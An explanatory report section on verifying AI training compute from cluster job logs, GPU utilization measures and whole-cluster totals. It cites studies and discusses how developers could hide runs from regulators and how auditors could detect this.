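Interactive sessions are the simplest case. Ana requests a node for eight hours, gets a command prompt, and runs whatever she likes. She might fix a bug in the morning and train a small model in the afternoon. If she starts each program with Slurm's launch command, Slurm records each one as a numbered step with its own start and end times. If she types "python train.py" instead, Slurm adds no step and records the whole session as one eight-hour entry.

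An inference server can run for weeks as one job and answer requests from anyone who can reach it. The job's accounting record would look the same whether the server had spent those weeks answering customers or generating training data for the company's next model.

The difference matters because training now involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) studies the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used a generator, which wrote the answers, and a trainer, which updated the model. The paper describes the generator as functionally identical to a large inference service. For the larger reasoning model, the generator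 used 68,500 GPU-hours and the trainer 27,400. A developer could run the generator as a separate job and accurately label it "inference". A total that counted only jobs labelled "training" would then miss 71 percent of the GPU-hours in this stage.

Some jobs contain a second scheduler, such as Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python programs over many machines. Ana's script starts a Ray process on each of her 16 nodes, and these processes form a small cluster inside her allocation. Her program then submits tasks to Ray, which schedules them on those nodes. Slurm records the Ray processes but not the tasks. Her 4,608 GPU-hours could be one training run or a thousand short experiments, and she could add tasks long after the job had started. Ray keeps its own logs, but by default it writes them to a temporary directory on each node, so the operator has to copy them elsewhere for an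 inspector to read later.

A job may also contain no workload. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 63-node cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. The main training job needed 60 nodes. When operators suspected that a node was slow or faulty, they started a single-node session on it so that the scheduler would leave it out of the main job. The node gpu119 spent 793 hours, or 6,344 GPU-hours, in such sessions while the main job ran without it. When an administrator withdraws a node for maintenance, the records show a downtime event with a reason, but these placeholder sessions look like ordinary jobs, so an inspector couldn't tell from the scheduler's records whether the GPUs were idle.

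### One workload in many jobs

Large training runs fail often. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 11 months of records from two Slurm clusters at Meta. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours between failures. After a failure, a run continues from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Meta also limited jobs to seven days, so a ten-week run would have needed at least ten jobs even without failures.

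Meta's clusters restarted some failed jobs automatically under the same job number. One 1,024-GPU job restarted 35 times. By default, `sacct` shows only the latest record for each job number, so it would list only the last of that job's 36 attempts. It hides older jobs for the same reason when their numbers are reused after a counter reset. Other restarts get new numbers, so Kokolis and colleagues had to group related jobs into a "job run" before they could study how efficiently a model had trained.

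Over 73 days, the Solar Open cluster's scheduler recorded 224 multi-node training sessions. The team's experiment tracker, which receives its data from the training program, listed 24 runs over 55 days. Adjusted for the different periods, that is about seven scheduler records for every tracked run. Many sessions failed before training began; only 13 of the 104 that staff started by hand got that far. Lablup linked automatic restarts by matching consecutive sessions with the same task name, but the campaign also went through several named versions and three stages with different settings.

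Stages can branch and merge as well as follow one another. At one point, the Olmo 3 team trained its larger model in two separate runs with different settings and merged the results. The merged model became the starting point for both a reasoning model and an instruction-following model. The shared stages used 1,120,912 GPU-hours, the reasoning model's own stages 96,561, and the instruction-following model's 7,128. Each model therefore took more than 1.1 million GPU-hours to make, but the two together took only about 1.2 million. An auditor has to include the shared stages in each model's total but count them only once in the cluster's total.

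The team trained its models in Texas but generated training data on Frontier, an American government supercomputer with AMD chips, so a job log from the Texas cluster would not include the data generation. That work took nearly 4.9 million GPU-hours, although these are not directly comparable with hours on the Nvidia H100s in Texas.

A developer who wanted to hide a large run could also divide it among jobs that run at the same time. If 128 one-node jobs exchange results over the cluster's network, they can train one model together, and no single record would look large. An auditor should therefore look for groups of jobs that start and stop together.

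### Adding up one training run

In the following fictional example, a company trains one model over several months, and its log contains 37 records of the work under four names. The last three columns are not standard fields in a Slurm record.

| Job name | User | Records | GPU-hours | Code version | Starts from | Saves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run7 | ana | 18 | 400,000 | a41 | nothing | /models/m1 |
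| run7-fix | ana | 9 | 150,000 | c07 | /models/m1 | /models/m2 |
| longdocs | ben | 4 | 30,000 | c07 | /models/m2 | /models/m3 |
| test-b | ben | 6 | 45,000 | e92 | /models/m3 | /models/m4 |

An auditor who looks up "run7" finds 64 percent of the run's 625,000 GPU-hours. Searching for all of ana's jobs finds 88 percent, but also returns everything else she ran in those months. The shared code version, c07, shows that ben's "longdocs" continued ana's work, but code versions don't connect the first or last group of jobs to anything.

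The checkpoint paths connect all four groups. Despite its name, "test-b" started from the model that "longdocs" had saved, which came from "run7-fix" and "run7". The auditor can follow the paths back from the finished model and add up the hours for all four groups.

Following the paths can also reveal missing work. Suppose the last checkpoint that "run7-fix" saved was from training step 110,000, but "longdocs" started from step 120,000. The other 10,000 steps must have run on another cluster or in a job that isn't in the log.

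Slurm's usual fields contain only part of this information. The submitted command might include a path if ana typed one, and administrators can set Slurm to store each job's script. But the script often starts another program that contains the details. Paths are also unreliable, since anyone with permission can rename a directory or copy a different model into it.

### What researchers could tell from scheduler data

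Without this extra information, even researchers with good access have struggled to work out what jobs did. In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) built a tool that advises users of a Harvard cluster on which GPUs to choose for running language models. They collected about 500,000 job records from Slurm, most with added statistics on each job's hardware use, but could identify only 903 jobs as resembling vLLM, a common inference program.

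That is fewer than one job in 500, but inference could have been far more common on the cluster, and the records give no way to find out. Balamurugan and Bush concluded that scheduler data shows how a job used a GPU but not what ran on it. They did not read users' job scripts, to protect their privacy, so a Verifier with the right to read scripts would probably do better. They knew what had run in their own 561 test runs because they had recorded the model, its settings and a fingerprint of the software each time.

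Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings every second from 756 GPUs on an academic cluster, mainly to study how much power GPUs waste while they wait. Even with these more detailed measurements, they needed job metadata to separate training from inference. They searched the metadata for keywords and describe the resulting labels as suitable only for coarse grouping. The labels were good enough for their study, since a few mislabelled jobs would hardly affect an average. But a Verifier may be looking for a single mislabelled job, and a developer who knows the keywords can avoid them.

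### Projects that counted all their computing

Developers can describe their own computing much better than outsiders can. The best public examples come from research on the environmental impact of AI, where several teams have counted their failed and exploratory runs as well as those that produced their final models.

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) provides an early example. More than a thousand researchers took part in the BLOOM project, which used a public supercomputer in France. Its experiments took 3.46 million GPU-hours in total, including 1.08 million for the final model. Work outside the final run therefore accounted for 69 percent of the GPU-hours but 63 percent of the energy, because many of the experiments ran on older GPUs that use less power.

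*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) did the same for earlier OLMo models, counting 813 development runs, including failed runs and trials of different settings. The 2026 paper breaks down the hours for Olmo 3 by training stage.

| Project | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.46 million | 1.08 million | 69% |
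| Earlier OLMo models | 1.65 million | 0.97 million | 41% |
| Olmo 3, without data generation | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82% |

The 2026 paper puts the share of GPU-hours spent outside final runs at about 50 percent for the earlier OLMo models, but the hours reported in the 2025 paper work out to 41 percent. The share rose steeply from either figure. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The share was 69 percent in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, and above 90 percent in every later stage. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for only 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three major AI companies.

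A Verifier who knows only about the final runs may have no description of most of a cluster's work. Olmo 3's development took 6.85 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat its largest pretraining run six times. A dishonest developer could label a secret run as a set of experiments, and the amount of compute would not look unusual.

These projects show that a developer can account for all its computing, even when the work is messy. But the teams were describing their own work and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Some of the work was also hard to classify. About 5 percent of the BLOOM project's energy went to "miscellaneous processes", such as benchmarking and data processing, and almost 6 percent to "other models". An auditor would want to examine the jobs in both categories.

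### Fields that would help an auditor

Operators could add most of the missing information without changing Slurm. On the Harvard cluster, the Jobstats monitoring platform already writes statistics into the job record's comment field, and Balamurugan and Bush found these statistics in about 92 percent of job records. A launch program could use the same field, or a linked file, to record what the job was working on.

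| Extra field | What an auditor could learn | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload number | which jobs the operator treats as one run | anyone who has the checkpoint fields |
| Hash of the code and settings | whether two jobs ran the same program in the same way | an auditor with access to the company's code |
| Hashes of input checkpoints and data | what the job started from | an auditor with access to storage |
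| Hashes of output checkpoints | what the job produced | an auditor with access to storage, or anyone who has the model |
| Purpose, chosen from a fixed list | how the operator classifies the work | an expert who can study the code and the results |
| Hash of any inner scheduler's log | which tasks ran inside the job | an auditor who receives that log |

The launch program should calculate the hashes itself, because a hash typed in by a user would be no more reliable than a job name. The code hash also has to cover the settings, since the same program can train a small test model or a very large one. Hashing checkpoints would not take long. Each Solar Open node saved about 20 gigabytes at a time, and one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second could process that in about 20 seconds.

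The operator should record the code, inputs and purpose in the log when the job starts, and the outputs when it ends. If the Verifier receives a root of the log every night, the operator has to label a long run before knowing how it turns out. Recording the inputs at the start also links failed restarts to the right run, even if they crash before saving anything.

Interactive sessions and Ray jobs are harder to describe in advance, because the user may not yet know what they will contain. An operator could allow interactive work only in small jobs and require full descriptions only for larger ones. On Meta's clusters, jobs using less than one server made up more than 90 percent of all jobs but less than 10 percent of GPU time. With that cutoff, most users would notice little difference, and the descriptions would still cover more than 90 percent of GPU time.

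A regulator that has only the hashes can check whether the records are consistent. It can see that one job's input was another job's output without learning anything about the model. Somebody has to read the code to find out what it does. Companies are unlikely to send their training code to a government, but they might let an outside auditor examine it on their premises and confirm that it matches the hashes in the log.

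Storage systems provide another check on the checkpoint fields. Lablup detected 523 checkpoints from bursts of writes to storage, without data from the training program. When a session started, the cluster read up to about 230 gigabytes a second as it loaded the checkpoint and training data. An auditor could compare such bursts of reads and writes with the times when jobs supposedly loaded or saved a model. The comparison would be more convincing where different companies run the storage and train the model, as on the Solar Open cluster, than where one company does both.

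The declared purpose is the hardest field to check. An expert can usually tell training code from inference code, but may not be able to tell whether an "experiment" was really a stage in making a product. Rerunning part of the work can show whether the code produces the declared output, but not what the developer intended to do with that output.

Output hashes are useful here because they don't depend on what a job was intended for. An auditor can hash a released model, find the job that saved it, and trace the inputs back to the beginning. If a stage the company called an experiment is on that path, its computing counts towards the model. The company may have compressed or converted the model before release, so the log must also include the jobs that did this. If the company keeps a model secret, the auditor has no finished model to start from.

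## From allocated hours to computation done

An auditor who knows which jobs belong to a training run must still work out how much computation those jobs did. Rules on AI models use floating-point operations, but a job log records GPUs and hours. Ana's GPUs might have calculated at close to full speed for nearly all of their 4,608 GPU-hours, or spent most of that time waiting for data. The measure premise requires the amounts in the records to match the computation done, so it depends on how well someone can convert GPU-hours into operations.

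### What counts as using a GPU

People use "utilization" for several different measures. In the table below, a job's figures normally fall from top to bottom because each measure leaves out something that the one above it includes.

| Measure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated time | time for which the scheduler assigned the GPU to the job | whether the job used the GPU |
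| Time with a program loaded | time for which a program was present on the GPU | whether the program did anything |
| Time with a GPU program running | time in which some code was running on the chip | how much of the chip it occupied |
| Share of processing units active | average share of the chip's units that had work | whether they were calculating or waiting |
| Hardware FLOP utilization | all operations done, divided by the most the chip could have done | whether the model needed those operations |
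| Model FLOP utilization (MFU) | operations the model needed, divided by the most the chip could have done | anything else the chip did |

Slurm's allocation record gives only the first of these. The others come from readings on the GPU or from the training program.

The most familiar measure of GPU utilization comes from nvidia-smi, a command that Nvidia supplies with its driver. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time when at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. The driver averages over at most one second, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel occupies.

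An Nvidia A100 has 108 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, that can work side by side. If a kernel keeps only one of them busy, nvidia-smi can still show 100 percent utilization, because a kernel is running the whole time. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, demonstrated this by running an endless loop on different numbers of units and comparing the nvidia-smi reading with a more detailed one called SM activity.

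SM activity is the share of time a unit had work, averaged over all units, so one busy unit out of 108 gives about 0.9 percent. It is a much better measure, but a unit also counts as active while it waits for data from memory. Nvidia's *Profiling* therefore describes a value of 80 percent or more as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU, and a value below 50 percent as a likely sign of ineffective use. A reading of 20 percent could mean either that a fifth of the units were busy all the time or that all of them were busy for a fifth of the time.

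An auditor could better estimate the number of operations from the activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. Each multiprocessor on an H100 can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores and 256 on its ordinary cores, although the tensor cores use numbers with fewer bits. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) argues that the ordinary cores contribute so little to AI work that tensor-core activity alone is a good guide to hardware FLOP utilization. Somebody could hide a run from this measurement by keeping it off the tensor cores, but the run would be many times slower.

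Even this counter is approximate. In a test in Nvidia's documentation, an A100 showed tensor activity of about 93 percent while doing about 253 trillion operations a second, or 81 percent of its rated peak of 312 trillion. The counter measures the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy, so it doesn't reflect changes in clock speed. Operators also have to pause these readings when developers use some of Nvidia's other tools, which leaves innocent gaps in the record.

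### Why MFU can miss a second program

MFU needs no reading from the chip. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it for language models, which process text in short pieces called tokens:

MFU = tokens per second × operations needed per token ÷ peak operations per second

The developer knows how many tokens the program processed each second and can calculate the operations per token from the model's design. This makes MFU convenient for comparing training programs, but it covers only the model that the developer describes. A second program's operations on the same GPUs would raise the tensor-core reading but wouldn't appear in the first program's MFU.

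A gap between the two measures can also have an innocent cause. Training consists of forward passes, in which the model processes text, and backward passes, which calculate how to change its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To save memory, many programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them later. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, the chip does about eight operations per parameter, but MFU includes only six.

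A job with an MFU of 30 percent could therefore have a hardware utilization of 40 percent from recomputation alone. If hardware utilization were 60 percent, recomputation would explain only a third of the gap. The auditor would then want to check for repeated steps, operations the approximation leaves out, and other programs on the same GPUs.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

With a figure for utilization, the conversion is simple:

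FLOP = accelerators × seconds × peak rate × utilization

Suppose a job record shows 1,024 H100s assigned for 72 hours (259,200 seconds). The H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second.

| Utilization | Computation done |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5% | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The accounting record would be identical in all three cases. It gives the number of accelerators and the time in seconds, and the peak rate comes from the manufacturer. Utilization has to come from another source, and it accounts for the eightfold difference between the last two rows.

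An H100's peak rate is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and some developers now use 8-bit numbers for much of their training. The true maximum for this record is therefore about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, unless the auditor knows that the job used only 16-bit numbers.

Chips don't always match their specifications. *LLMQ* (2025), which tests training on cheaper GPUs, reports that an Nvidia L40S reached about three quarters of its advertised peak in a large matrix multiplication, while an RTX 5060 Ti reached up to 108 percent. An auditor who needs a firm maximum for the computation done should test the chip or add a margin to its advertised peak.

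### How the European Commission estimates training compute

The formula already has an official use under the EU's AI Act, which places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating that compute.

The annex describes two approaches to estimating computation. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of GPUs, the duration in seconds, the peak rate and the average "GPU utilisation". If the number of GPUs changes, the provider can apply the formula to each period and add the results. The architecture-based approach counts the operations that the model's design requires, regardless of hardware. For many large language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training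 tokens.

Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever number format they use, so an 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one.

In one worked example, the Commission knew from a model's documentation that training had taken 370,000 H100-hours. It had no utilization figure, so it assumed 50 percent and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That estimate would be accurate to within 30 percent only if the true utilization was between about 35 and 65 percent. At 18 percent utilization, which one developer reported in 2026, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

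The annex doesn't specify which kind of utilization to use. A provider who used an nvidia-smi reading of 98 percent for a job with an MFU of 40 percent would overstate its computation by a factor of almost two and a half. MFU seems the closest match, because the Commission lets providers leave out recomputation. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standardized methods.

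Providers can leave out of the total any operations the GPUs performed for model evaluations, exploratory research or the training of separate models that score answers. But if a provider uses a model to generate private training data, it has to count all of that computation. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. An auditor therefore needs to know each job's purpose as well as its utilization.

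The developer in *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, used the hardware-based approach. Its team estimated utilization for each phase of training and added up the computation to get 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the AI Act's threshold. One phase ran for about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs but used only about 2,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying the largest number of GPUs by the full duration would have given 10,240 GPU-hours. A job log helps avoid this overestimate because it shows how many GPUs were assigned at each point.

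### Utilization in large training runs

Developers usually report MFU for their main training runs, where they have a strong financial reason to use the chips well. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on clusters of H100s. Other runs have had much lower MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for the steady part of pretraining and 18 percent when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. Both figures cover only executed training steps, so an average over the whole allocation would be lower if the GPUs sat idle between a failure and the next restart.

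Utilization can vary as much between the phases of one project as between companies. EngGPT2's pretraining averaged about 21 percent over 23 days and peaked at 31 percent. The next main phase averaged about 8 percent, partly because of how it processed its data, and the final phases stayed well below 10 percent. An auditor who applied the pretraining average to the 8 percent phase would estimate more than two and a half times the computation actually done.

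Later phases of training often include a lot of text generation, which tends to be limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* notes that in this case ordinary GPU utilization may stay high while MFU falls. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a developer's compute, a single utilization figure for the whole project becomes less useful.

### What cluster measurements have found

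Two recent studies measured what GPUs did during their allocated time. Lei and colleagues took per-second readings on six types of GPU between 4 February and 7 March 2026 and used Slurm's records to match the readings to individual jobs. They could attribute 93 percent of the energy used by an academic cluster's 756 GPUs to users' jobs. This result alone might suggest that the job log is a good record of what the GPUs did.

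The picture inside the jobs was less tidy. For jobs of at least two hours, which used 91 percent of the energy attributed to jobs, they divided the allocated GPU time into three states:

| State of the GPU | Share of allocated time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 61% | 83% |
| Program loaded but almost idle | 15% | 10% |
| No program loaded | 24% | 7% |

If ana's job followed this pattern, her GPUs would have been active for about 2,800 of their 4,608 GPU-hours and had no program loaded for about 1,100. Some of the jobs began with long preparations that did not use the GPUs, such as downloading a large model.

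The 61 percent figure is probably much higher than the share of peak operations that these GPUs achieved, because a GPU could count as active while doing little computation. The study counted a GPU as almost idle only if its processing and memory readings all stayed below 5 percent, and its data transfers below a gigabyte a second, for at least five seconds. A GPU with 6 percent of its units active would count as active, and so would one that was mainly moving data.

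Sheinberg and colleagues measured SM activity, or how much of each chip was active, ten times a second. They installed their tool on a cluster of 319 A100s at Princeton University in the autumn of 2024 and analyzed ten days of data, covering 7,399 jobs from 150 users. SM activity averaged 29 percent across the cluster, and half of the jobs averaged below 5 percent. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several, so the cluster was not short of work.

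The figure for half of the jobs can be misleading because it gives a one-minute test the same weight as a week of training. About 18 percent of jobs never used their GPUs, but most of these lasted less than a minute, and together they held only 2.8 percent of the allocated GPU time. Longer jobs also used their GPUs more fully. A third of single-GPU jobs that ran for more than eight hours averaged above 50 percent utilization, compared with a tenth of all single-GPU jobs. The cluster's 29 percent is more relevant to a regulator interested in large training runs, though even that figure includes time when units were waiting for memory.

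*Operational Strategies for Non-Disruptive Scheduling Transitions in Production HPC Systems* (MacLachlan, Creech et al., 2026) describes three jobs at George Washington University that occupied a GPU node over five days with little or no use of its GPUs. The cluster assigned whole nodes at the time, and some users chose GPU nodes for ordinary work because their jobs would start sooner. An auditor who expected allocation to match use would find these jobs suspicious, and one who converted the five days into FLOP at 40 percent utilization would count a large amount of AI computing that never happened.

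### Would AI companies look the same?

Neither study describes a cluster much like a leading AI company's. At Princeton, chemists and chemical engineers accounted for about 61 percent of the allocated GPU time. About 95 percent of jobs requested a single GPU, and only seven jobs ran on more than one node. A small simulation on one A100 may leave most of the chip idle and may not seem worth optimizing. There is more reason to optimize a training run that occupies thousands of GPUs for months, because a small gain in speed can save millions of dollars.

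Lei and colleagues likewise warn against applying their averages to industry as a whole. Academic clusters run more short tests and interactive sessions, although excluding jobs under two hours removes many of them. The training jobs they could identify were almost idle for about 13 percent of the time they had a program loaded, compared with 61 percent for jobs that answered users' requests as they arrived. A company's result would therefore depend heavily on how much of its cluster serves users.

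There is some direct evidence from companies, and it doesn't suggest that allocation is a reliable measure there either. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analyzed 40.1 million execution records released by Alibaba. In 52.7 percent of them, the scheduler placed the job on a machine, usually one with enough GPUs, but the job never became ready to run. A job counts as ready when it has its GPUs and has finished downloading and starting its software. The figure is a share of records, not GPU-hours, so it may include many brief failures. Still, an inspector who assumed that every record with GPUs represented some computation would be wrong about more than half of these records.

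Zhang and Liao also cite a review that puts typical GPU utilization between 25 and 50 percent at Alibaba, Microsoft, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and other organizations. Sheinberg and colleagues say that several well-known studies of company clusters used the coarse reading from Nvidia's driver. The share of the chips in use may therefore have been lower.

Google has published the most careful account of how a company measures this. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, explain why the company looks beyond "occupancy", the share of accelerators that the scheduler has allocated to jobs. An accelerator can be allocated but stuck waiting for data, or it can run badly written code. They split the efficiency of Google's TPUs into three factors, which they multiply together:

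| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Scheduling goodput | the share of the fleet's time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once |
| Runtime goodput | the share of that time spent on progress that the job saves |
| Program goodput | the time the work would take at the chips' peak rate, divided by the time it took |

Scheduling goodput was above 95 percent for jobs of every size. Wongpanich and colleagues don't give fleet-wide values for the other two factors, because Google keeps many of its measurements confidential. If they were 90 and 45 percent, for example, overall efficiency would be about 38 percent, even with scheduling goodput at 95 percent. The only large run for which they give a figure, a 500-billion-parameter language model on 1,024 TPUs, reached a much higher 72 percent of peak.

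Goodput measures useful progress, so it can understate the computation the chips performed. If a job fails an hour after saving its last checkpoint, runtime goodput leaves out that hour, even if the chips were calculating at full speed throughout. This suits Google, which wants to know how much useful work its spending produced. A Verifier looking for hidden work would also need to know about operations that contributed nothing to the declared job.

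### A maximum with room beneath it

In nearly all of these measurements, the GPUs did less than their allocation would have allowed, so allocated hours usually overstate the computation done. A record with the right number and type of GPUs, the right times and a realistic peak rate gives a maximum for what the job could have computed. If one of those details is wrong, the record can still understate the work, for example when Slurm repairs a runaway job and reduces its recorded usage to zero.

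An upper bound on computation can be enough to show that training stayed below a legal threshold. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2.8 million H100 GPU-hours at the 16-bit peak rate, or about 1.4 million at the 8-bit peak rate. The final training stages of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 1.2 million GPU-hours, so they were below the threshold even if every chip ran at its 8-bit peak throughout. A regulator could conclude this without any data on utilization. The separate work on Frontier to generate training data would not count under the Commission's guidelines if that data is public.

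The log is much less useful when the maximum is above the threshold or when the developer may have run something extra inside a declared job. Suppose the developer declares that the job in the earlier record, which used 1,024 H100s for 72 hours, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That requires about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, which gives an MFU of 18 percent. An inspector would have no obvious reason to object, because Beam's average was the same.

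But if the training program could really run at 40 percent, the declared work would have taken less than 33 of the 72 hours. In the rest of the time, the same GPUs could have done another 5.7 × 10^22 operations, as many as EngGPT2's entire training took. The developer might have trained the declared model for longer than it admitted, or trained a second model after the first had finished. In each case, the scheduler would record one job with the same start and end.

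A second program could also run at the same time as the first. Sheinberg and colleagues found a job on 16 GPUs, probably AI training, that for 12 hours spent about one second in every seven idle because its GPUs were waiting for each other. Half of the GPUs' memory was free. They suggest that operators fill such gaps with other people's jobs. A developer could use the same gaps for work it didn't want to declare, although it would have to keep the second program from slowing the first too much.

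An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by testing the declared program's speed. If the log holds a hash of the code and settings, the auditor can run the same program on the same kind of nodes for an hour and measure how many tokens it processes. A result close to 18 percent MFU would support the developer's account. A result of 40 percent would leave more than half of the job's time unexplained, and the developer would have to show that failures, slow storage or some other delay accounted for it. The test depends on the hash matching the program that ran, and an hour-long test without interruptions won't reproduce those of a long job. The result would still be much stronger evidence than an allocation record, which would look the same whether the cluster was busy or idle.

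## Adding the declared jobs up to the cluster's total

A developer can usually explain why a single job ran slowly. But if the unexplained time in all of a cluster's jobs adds up to enough for another training run, the Verifier needs more than explanations. Compute accounting therefore looks at the whole cluster over a fixed period. The Verifier works out how much computing the cluster could have done, subtracts everything it can confirm, and asks what a cheat could have done with the rest:

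capacity = verified declared use + verified idle time + residual

An operator can show that no forbidden run took place even if the residual isn't zero, as long as it is too small to contain such a run. A residual of 10^24 FLOP would be small enough for a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP, but far too large for a rule that starts at 10^23 FLOP.

The job log supplies only one part of this sum, the operator's declaration of what ran, which the Verifier has to test. Adding invented jobs to the log wouldn't shrink the residual, because only confirmed work counts. Capacity is calculated from the chips' peak rate and the number of chips, and an inspector can check that number against purchase invoices. Idle time also needs outside evidence, and is easiest to confirm when the chips are off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confirming that they are off by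 measuring the data centre's power draw, accounting for any on-site generators, or possibly by using thermal imaging.

### An example with 20,000 GPUs

Suppose a cluster of 20,000 H100s runs for 90 days. That is 43.2 million GPU-hours, or about 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP at the 16-bit peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so the Verifier assumes that utilization could not have exceeded 45 percent.

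The job log covers 98 percent of the cluster's GPU-hours. The Verifier has confirmed that the declared jobs did the work listed for them, which corresponds to an average utilization of 35 percent. At 45 percent utilization, the same work would have taken 78 percent of the declared time, so the GPUs could have done something else in the other 22 percent.

| Where a hidden run could fit | GPU-hours | Computation possible at 45% utilization |
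|---|---|---|
| Time missing from the job log | 0.9 million | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Slack inside recorded jobs | 9.4 million | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total residual | 10.3 million | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The slack inside recorded jobs could hold about eleven times as much computation as the missing time. If the operator prevented every lost record and every direct login, the residual would still be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the operator left the gaps in the log but could show that its jobs had averaged 40 percent utilization instead of 35, the residual would fall just below the threshold. A hidden run that used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization could do about twice as many operations as estimated here.

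An average of 35 percent could mean that the GPUs ran at 45 percent for 78 percent of the time and spent the rest waiting for data or repairs. Studies of real clusters have found plenty of such waiting. If the operator could prove that the GPUs were idle while they waited, the slack would disappear.

### Three ways to compare the totals

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do compute accounting with sensors outside the chips:

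| Option | Total to explain | Part that declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume that declared work ran efficiently | active chip-hours | declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU) |
| B. Estimate the operations from measurements | operations the chips performed | declared operations × (hardware FLOP utilization ÷ MFU) |
| C. Recognize the declared work | active chip-hours | chip-hours in which the measurements match a verified workload |

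"Declared operations" are the operations that the declared models needed, counted once the Verifier has confirmed that the work took place. Certificates issued by the chips could provide this count more directly, if the software for them existed.

The example above uses option A. The declared jobs needed 5.3 × 10^25 operations. A GPU running at 45 percent utilization does about 1.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the declared work accounts for 32.9 million of the 43.2 million GPU-hours. The Verifier can count active chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Counting them is the easy part, since the industry also usually bills by the chip-hour.

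The assumed MFU is much harder to get right. If the cluster's best achievable utilization were 50 percent instead of 45, the residual would rise from 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating MFU from similar workloads or from a theoretical model of the hardware. They say training commonly reaches about 50 percent, but developers reported averages of 18 to 43 percent for the main training runs in the previous section. A high assumption makes cheating harder, but it also leaves an honest developer with slow software unable to explain all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier could help such a developer improve its software, perhaps for payment. A government might hesitate to do that for a rival.

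Option B doesn't require guessing how efficiently the work ran, but recomputation can make its result ambiguous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be recomputation or a secret program.

The Verifier therefore has to decide how much recomputation to allow. If it allows none, a quarter of the operations in a program that repeats every forward pass remain unexplained. If it allows the eight operations that such a program performs for every six the model needs, a developer who avoids recomputation can do secret work equal to a third of its declared work. An agreement could ban recomputation, but that would make training less efficient. Option B suits inference better, because inference doesn't normally involve recomputation.

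Baker and colleagues also point out that a measurement may fit more than one explanation. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, while the readings from a second server fit either 200 of task A or 100 of task B. The developer runs 200 of task B on the first server and 200 of task A on the second, but declares 100 of task A on the first and 100 of task B on the second. The declaration matches both servers' readings but omits half of the operations. The Verifier could prevent this by requiring declarations that assign each task to the server that does it more efficiently.

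Option C is to look for the pattern that a workload leaves in power use or network traffic. This could support option A, because a program that ran more efficiently than the Verifier thought possible might also have an unfamiliar pattern. But a developer might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern.

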